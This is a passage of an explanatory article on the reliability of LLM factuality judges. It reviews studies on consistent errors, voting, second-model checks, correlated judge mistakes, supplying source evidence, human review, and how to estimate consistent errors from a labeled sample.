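Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how far a judge's own knowledge limits it. They built BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions written by financial professionals, and had experts label about 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect. The main result, as summarised in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026), was that judges without a reference answer agreed with the experts mainly on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. A judge is therefore least reliable on the questions it finds hard, and a chatbot of similar ability probably finds many of them hard too.

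A judge may also lack the source. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give an example from RAGTruth. Someone asked a chatbot what homeowners typically pay to build an upper storey, and the chatbot replied that the passages it had found didn't allow an estimate. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in any of three runs, since the reply is fluent and suitably cautious. But one of the passages gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The same judge flagged the reply when its prompt included the passages.

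Finally, a judge can have all the facts and still apply the wrong standard. It may take "opened" to mean "inaugurated", or look only for false statements when the developer also wants it to report omissions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a possible case of this in ratings of essays by people learning English. Human raters put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two of five levels. Three LLM judges and Jev, the model mentioned earlier that doesn't write out its reasoning, each put at most 4.2% there. Part of the gap comes from rounding, because nearly half of the human averages fell midway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up. They suspect that the raters also followed conventions missing from the judges' prompt, but they didn't test this by adding the conventions to the prompt.

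### How many errors are consistent

Zhang and colleagues measured how often consistent answers are wrong in finance. They drew 200 questions from each of four datasets. Three contain multiple-choice questions from professional exams, and the fourth, FinQA, asks for calculations from financial tables. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered each question in its original form and after up to ten types of change, such as paraphrasing the question, translating it or shuffling the options, with three versions of each type. This gave 23,170 observations, each covering one question and one type of change.

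The consistency score for a multiple-choice question is

score = 1 − H / log n

where n is the number of answers and H is their entropy, which is 0 if they all match and log n if they all differ. If one of four answers differs from the rest, the score is 0.59, so only four matching answers pass the usual threshold of 0.8. These are the results at that threshold:

| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
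|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or above | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| **All** | **21,156** | **2,014** | **8.7%** |

Consistency clearly helps predict whether an answer is correct, since inconsistent answers were wrong almost six times as often as consistent ones. A filter that accepts only consistent answers would keep 89.7% of all answers and cut the error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%, but it would still accept 60% of the wrong answers.

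A stricter threshold hardly helps. Consistent errors made up 7.2% of observations at a threshold of 0.5 and still 5.05% at a threshold of 1, which requires complete agreement. Of the 1,213 consistent errors in the table, 77.7% were the identical wrong answer in every altered version. The true share may be higher, because about 96% of these errors had a perfect consistency score, and the test for identical answers may have counted some equivalent answers as different.

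The share of errors that were consistent also varied by dataset. It was 48% on the easier of two exams for financial analysts, 58% on the harder one, 60% on an exam in technical analysis and 83% on FinQA. The FinQA figure is surprising, because a calculation can go wrong in many ways, so its errors should vary. The models may have misread tables the same way each time, or read some questions differently from whoever wrote the answer key.

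These models answered questions rather than judging texts, so the percentages don't carry over directly to a factuality judge. Most of the altered versions changed the question, whereas a vote repeats the same prompt. The test closest to voting repeated each question with different instructions on how to reason. In that test, consistent errors made up about 5% of observations for both models, close to the overall rate.

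The pattern probably holds for judges too. A judge without a reference has to know the answer to check it, so a false belief that makes a model answer wrongly every time should also make it judge wrongly every time. The contract study in the last section used a task much closer to judging, and unanimous answers were still wrong 8–20% of the time. A judge with a good source relies less on what it learned in training, so fewer of its errors should come from false beliefs.

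*Too Consistent to Detect*, which found that these errors don't become rarer as models grow, uses a stricter definition. An error counts as consistent only if the model's greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all mean the same thing. The paper tested several ways of detecting errors in four open models' answers to trivia and science questions. These are the ranges of AUROC:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
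|---|---|---|
| Measure how widely sampled answers differ in meaning | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Ask the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Train a classifier on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The definition explains much of the first row. If the researchers pick out errors on which every answer agrees, a method that looks for disagreement cannot detect them. The other two rows are more informative because they show that consistent errors are also harder to detect by other means, but that a model's activations contain signs of error that are absent from its repeated answers. A developer can read those activations only if the model's weights are available.

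### When voting hurts on most questions

A vote doesn't need unanimous errors to fail. It is enough for one wrong answer to be the most common. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens with two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Each model answered every question at least 64 times:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
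|---|---|---|
| **Questions on which voting lowered accuracy** | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| **Average accuracy of one run** | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| **Average accuracy of a vote over 64 runs** | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| **Accuracy of the vote where the runs agreed most** | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised average accuracy. If a single run has a 10% chance of being right and a wrong option is clearly more popular, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 10 points. Where the right option is the most popular, voting can raise accuracy by far more, up to 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama. The share of questions on which voting lowers accuracy therefore overstates the overall harm. But users who ask those questions are less likely to get a right answer, and average accuracy doesn't show this.

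Agreement between runs was a poor guide to which votes to trust. Even where Llama's runs agreed most, their most common answer was right only 28.6% of the time, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing. Both models are small, old and close to guessing on these questions, so a strong judge should do better on ordinary texts. Its agreement could still be a poor guide on specialised claims beyond its knowledge.

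The models' token probabilities didn't help either. When one of Qwen's runs disagreed with the most common answer, it usually gave its own answer just as high a probability. In at least three quarters of those runs, the chosen option was more than 20,000 times as probable as the next one. Among runs on the same question, right answers had no higher probability than wrong ones. This is what one would expect if the reasoning hides the model's uncertainty before it answers. A separate assessment of each finished run, as in Taubenfeld and colleagues' method, might still add something.

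### Asking a second model

If a chatbot always gives the same wrong date, a model with different training may give another one. Xue and colleagues use this to extend the resampling of the writer. A second model also answers the original question several times, and a program compares its answers with the chatbot's. The combined score is

score = (1 − λ) × D_self + λ × D_cross

where D_self is the average disagreement among the chatbot's own answers, D_cross is the average disagreement between its answers and the second model's, and λ sets the weight of the second model. Suppose the chatbot answers "31 March" ten times out of ten, so D_self is 0. If the second model says "31 March" twice and "15 May" eight times, D_cross is 0.8. With λ at 0.5, the score rises from 0 to 0.4, and the date becomes suspect.

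With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the largest gain in AUROC averaged 0.10 on two sets of questions and 0.07 on a third. Even a second model weaker than the first sometimes helped, presumably because it contained some knowledge that the stronger one lacked.

To save money, Xue and colleagues also propose consulting the second model only when the first model's answers disagree moderately. If the answers agree closely, the program accepts them without a second opinion. In the example, it would accept "31 March" because D_self is 0. The rule therefore saves money by skipping the group containing the consistent errors. The saving is also modest, because keeping 95% of the gain required a second opinion on 72–87% of questions.

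*Too Consistent to Detect* directly tested whether a second model helps detect consistent errors. The second model reads the first model's answer, and a classifier uses the activations of both. Adding the second model raised AUROC on consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08 when the classifier had been trained on the same kind of question, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when it had not. A second model with only 3 billion parameters also helped a little.

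The gain was smaller in other tests. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) describes a system called FINCH-ZK. As in SelfCheckGPT, a judge compares each sentence of a response with a set of new answers, and a program averages the results. But in FINCH-ZK, several models write the new answers, using reworded versions of the original question. The program flags the whole response if any sentence scores high enough.

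On FELM, a set of 847 responses with human labels, FINCH-ZK's balanced accuracy for whole responses was 74.0%. It was 72.1% when Claude 4 Sonnet wrote all the new answers, so using other models as well added only about 2 points. For single sentences, balanced accuracy was 69.8% in both cases. Changing the judge that compares the sentences, or the way the system queries it, raised this to as much as 80.1%. FINCH-ZK also missed almost half of the responses that contained errors.

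On GPQA Diamond, Goel and colleagues also compared voting over one model's answers with voting over answers from several models. Using several models raised accuracy from 67.7% to 73.7% for Llama 4 Maverick, but lowered it from 73.2% to 71.2% for Claude 4 Sonnet, a difference of four questions. Mixing models seems to help the weaker ones most, and a developer who already uses the strongest available judge may gain nothing by adding worse ones.

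### Whether different judges make the same mistakes

A second judge can correct a consistent error only if it doesn't make the same one. In the financial study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors on 4,264 items that both had answered, 3.5 times the 44.9 that Zhang and colleagues expected by chance. That chance figure appears to cover errors of every kind, not just consistent ones, and the models shared 282 errors in all, so the true excess is probably larger. But the items are variations on at most 800 questions, so one hard question can count several times.

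Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges that rate texts against written criteria repeat one another's errors even more often. They took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident in each of seven datasets and checked how three LLM judges had rated the same items. Of the 252 ratings, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Independent errors would have led to 50.3%, after allowing for each judge's general tendency to rate too low or too high. For another model of this kind, Perplexity's Decider, the share was 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%.

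Neither more reasoning nor a better model solved the problem. LLM judges on a high reasoning setting repeated 97.2% of Jev's confident errors, and more expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8%. No jury that combined the judges' ratings was reliably better than the best single judge. Passing Jev's doubtful items to one of the three original LLM judges usually cut the cost by more than half, but it raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best of those four judges, even when the researchers chose the threshold in hindsight.

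By contrast, the errors of three leading judges in RuVerBench overlapped by only 16–21%. Similarly, in *Too Consistent to Detect*, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made consistent errors.

These results conflict less than they seem, because a low overlap can still be well above chance. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 checks. If their errors are independent, they share about 10, or 5% of the 190 checks that at least one of them gets wrong. An overlap of 20% would mean about 33 shared errors, more than three times the number expected by chance.

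Some of the difference is probably real, though, and three things may explain it:

- **Which errors the researchers counted.** The financial study counted consistent errors, and Rao and Callison-Burch picked confident ones. Both kinds are more likely to come from something that models have in common, such as a widespread misconception or a reading of the prompt that seems natural. A count of all errors also includes occasional slips.
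- **What the judges had to do.** Exam questions depend heavily on knowledge, and models that learned from similar texts may have learned the same mistakes. In RuVerBench, the judges had to find evidence in long reports and logs, and different judges may overlook different passages.
- **How clear the right answer was.** Several people had rated 72 of Jev's 84 confident errors, and they disagreed with one another on 62 of those, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

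The number of possible answers also matters, because two models that are both wrong can give different answers to the free-form questions in *Too Consistent to Detect* but must give the same answer to a yes-or-no question.

A second judge therefore helps more with oversights in long texts than with popular misconceptions or unstated conventions. How well it does on the items that the first judge gets wrong matters more than who developed it, and measuring this requires labels for those items.

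### Showing the judge the right evidence

New evidence can correct errors that all judges share. Kumar and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge 1,100 human-labeled claims from eleven datasets, with and without the source document. Balanced accuracy was 56.5–58.7% without the document and 77.5–79.5% with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the worst judge with the document beat the best one without it by almost 19 points.

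Voting did not make up for the missing document. Without the document, Gemini's verdicts on these claims were only slightly better than chance, even though each was a majority vote over three runs.

Giving a judge the source can help by making it flag fewer correct sentences, even if it also catches fewer errors. On news summaries, a judge without the article caught 93% of the faulty sentences, but only because it flagged almost everything, including 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it caught 84% of the faulty sentences and flagged 31% of the correct ones. A judge that can't check a claim may be consistently suspicious as easily as consistently lenient.

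Many developers already have a reference answer for each test question and might use it in place of the source. Kumar and colleagues tried this on the news summaries and on HaluEval's factual questions, each of which has one correct answer. The figures are balanced accuracies:

| Evidence in the prompt | News summaries | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 64.5% |
| Reference answer | 55.2% | 91.9% |
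| Source | 76.9% | 85.2% |
| Source and reference answer | 61.8% | 90.3% |

For factual questions, giving the judge the reference answer worked better than giving it the source. For summaries, the reference summary didn't help on its own, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. A reference summary is only one of many good summaries, so it leaves out many true details. The judge seems to have treated those details as unsupported, even when the article in the prompt supported them.

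The result for factual questions may be too favourable. A correct answer in this test largely repeats the reference, which makes it easy to approve, and HaluEval's made-up answers tend to be much longer than its correct ones. But the judge also caught slightly more of the made-up answers with the reference (88.2%) than with the source (85.0%). Like Krumdick and colleagues' result, this suggests that a reference answer can replace knowledge the judge lacks.

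The evidence must also match the question. Kumar and colleagues found that the judge made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer with no source, 7.5 with the correct source, and 20.9 with a source that belonged to a different question. A system that searches for evidence can therefore make its judge worse if it retrieves the wrong document.

However, the judge doesn't need the whole source. Given just the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. It made slightly more false complaints, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36. Shortening the source this way would also reduce the compute needed for repeated runs.

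A judge that misreads the criterion needs a different remedy. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues varied whether the judge received the source and whether it received a list of requirements that define an error. The whole gain in errors found came from the source. The list had the largest effect on false complaints, removing about 3.6 per error-free answer. A judge that consistently misses unsupported claims probably needs the source, while one that consistently objects to acceptable text may need a better definition of an error.

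Evidence also has limits. Balanced accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 70.0% with long documents to check, and from 61.4% to 63.9% in dialogues. The judge had the evidence in these cases but apparently couldn't use it well.

Acting on the verdicts of a judge that lacks necessary information can make responses worse. In another experiment, a judge reviewed responses without seeing the instructions they were supposed to follow, and the writer revised them to address the judge's complaints. The share of instructions followed fell from 84% to 70%. When the writer was told to revise but given no complaints, the share rose to 87%.

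### What human reviewers add

People can supply evidence and judgment that a model lacks, but they also miss errors. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied this with 541 chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers were among the annotators who first checked each section of each response for factual errors. A GPT-5 judge then checked the same sections.

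Whenever the annotators disagreed among themselves or with the judge, the section went to two further groups. Medical experts relied on their training, and professional fact-checkers looked for published evidence. Both saw the earlier comments before they gave a final decision. The table compares one annotator and the judge with the resulting labels:

| | Errors found, by experts' labels | Errors found, by fact-checkers' labels | Flags that were right, by experts' labels | Flags that were right, by fact-checkers' labels |
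|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One annotator** | 21% | 20% | 87% | 75% |
| **GPT-5 judge** | 71% | 80% | 90% | 90% |

The judge found three to four times as many errors as a single annotator. But it missed errors that annotators caught, so Cecil and Freedman recommend using it alongside people. The annotators and the judge may both have missed other errors. In 35 sections, the researchers expected an error because they had put a false claim into the question, but neither the annotators nor the judge reported one.

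These figures may overstate the judge's performance. The reviewers looked mainly at sections that someone had flagged, and the judge's comments could have persuaded them. When the researchers ran the judge again and scored its new verdicts against the old labels, it found fewer errors and made more false complaints, although it still found far more errors than an annotator did.

Careful reviewers also disagreed. When two medical experts reviewed the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time, and two fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time. In 12% of their first judgments, the experts said they needed to do more research. Some of these disagreements are about whether something, such as a missing detail or a wrong citation, counts as an error.

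The study also shows that incomplete labels can be misleading. All the annotators of a section agreed on an error in only six sections. Measured against labels based on such unanimous decisions, 2% of the judge's complaints were right. After expert review, the figure was 90%. A complaint that a judge makes consistently can therefore look like an error because the annotators missed a real fault.

### Checking a labeled sample

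A labeled sample can show how many of a judge's errors are consistent, which repeated runs alone can't. Zhang and colleagues recommend labeling a small sample before relying on consistency in a new field. The developer picks texts at random, has people label them with the source at hand, and runs the judge several times on each. People should label the texts before seeing the judge's verdicts, which might otherwise sway them.

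Suppose a developer labels 300 replies and runs the judge five times on each:

| Correct runs out of five | Replies |
|---|---|
| 5 | 225 |
| 4 | 21 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 0 | 30 |

A single run is right 83.8% of the time on average, and a majority vote is right 85.0% of the time. The majority vote is wrong on 45 replies, and on 30 of these (67%) the judge was wrong in every run. If the developer accepted only unanimous verdicts, 30 of the 255 accepted verdicts (11.8%) would still be wrong. Further runs would do little for these 30 replies, so this judge needs better evidence or instructions more than additional votes.

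A sample of 45 errors gives only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 79% for the share that are consistent. Five runs also can't distinguish a judge that is always wrong about a reply from one that is right 10% of the time, because the second judge would be wrong in all five runs 59% of the time. This hardly matters here, since voting wouldn't help in either case.

The sample has to include replies on which all the runs agree. A sample of disputed replies alone would contain no consistent errors, so the developer would overestimate how much voting can achieve. A developer with little money for labels might still prefer disputed replies, because errors are easier to find there. In the financial study, about 34 of every 100 inconsistent answers were wrong, compared with about 6 of every 100 consistent ones. At the latter rate, finding 30 consistent errors would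 take about 500 labeled consistent answers.

The developer can then try the remedies on the 30 replies that the judge always gets wrong. Adding the leaflet to the prompt may correct some of them, and a clearer definition of "opened" may correct others. If a different judge gets them right from the same prompt, the first judge probably lacked knowledge or skill. If every judge gets a reply wrong, the developer should recheck the label. The developer should also test each change on replies that the judge already gets right, in case it causes more false alarms.
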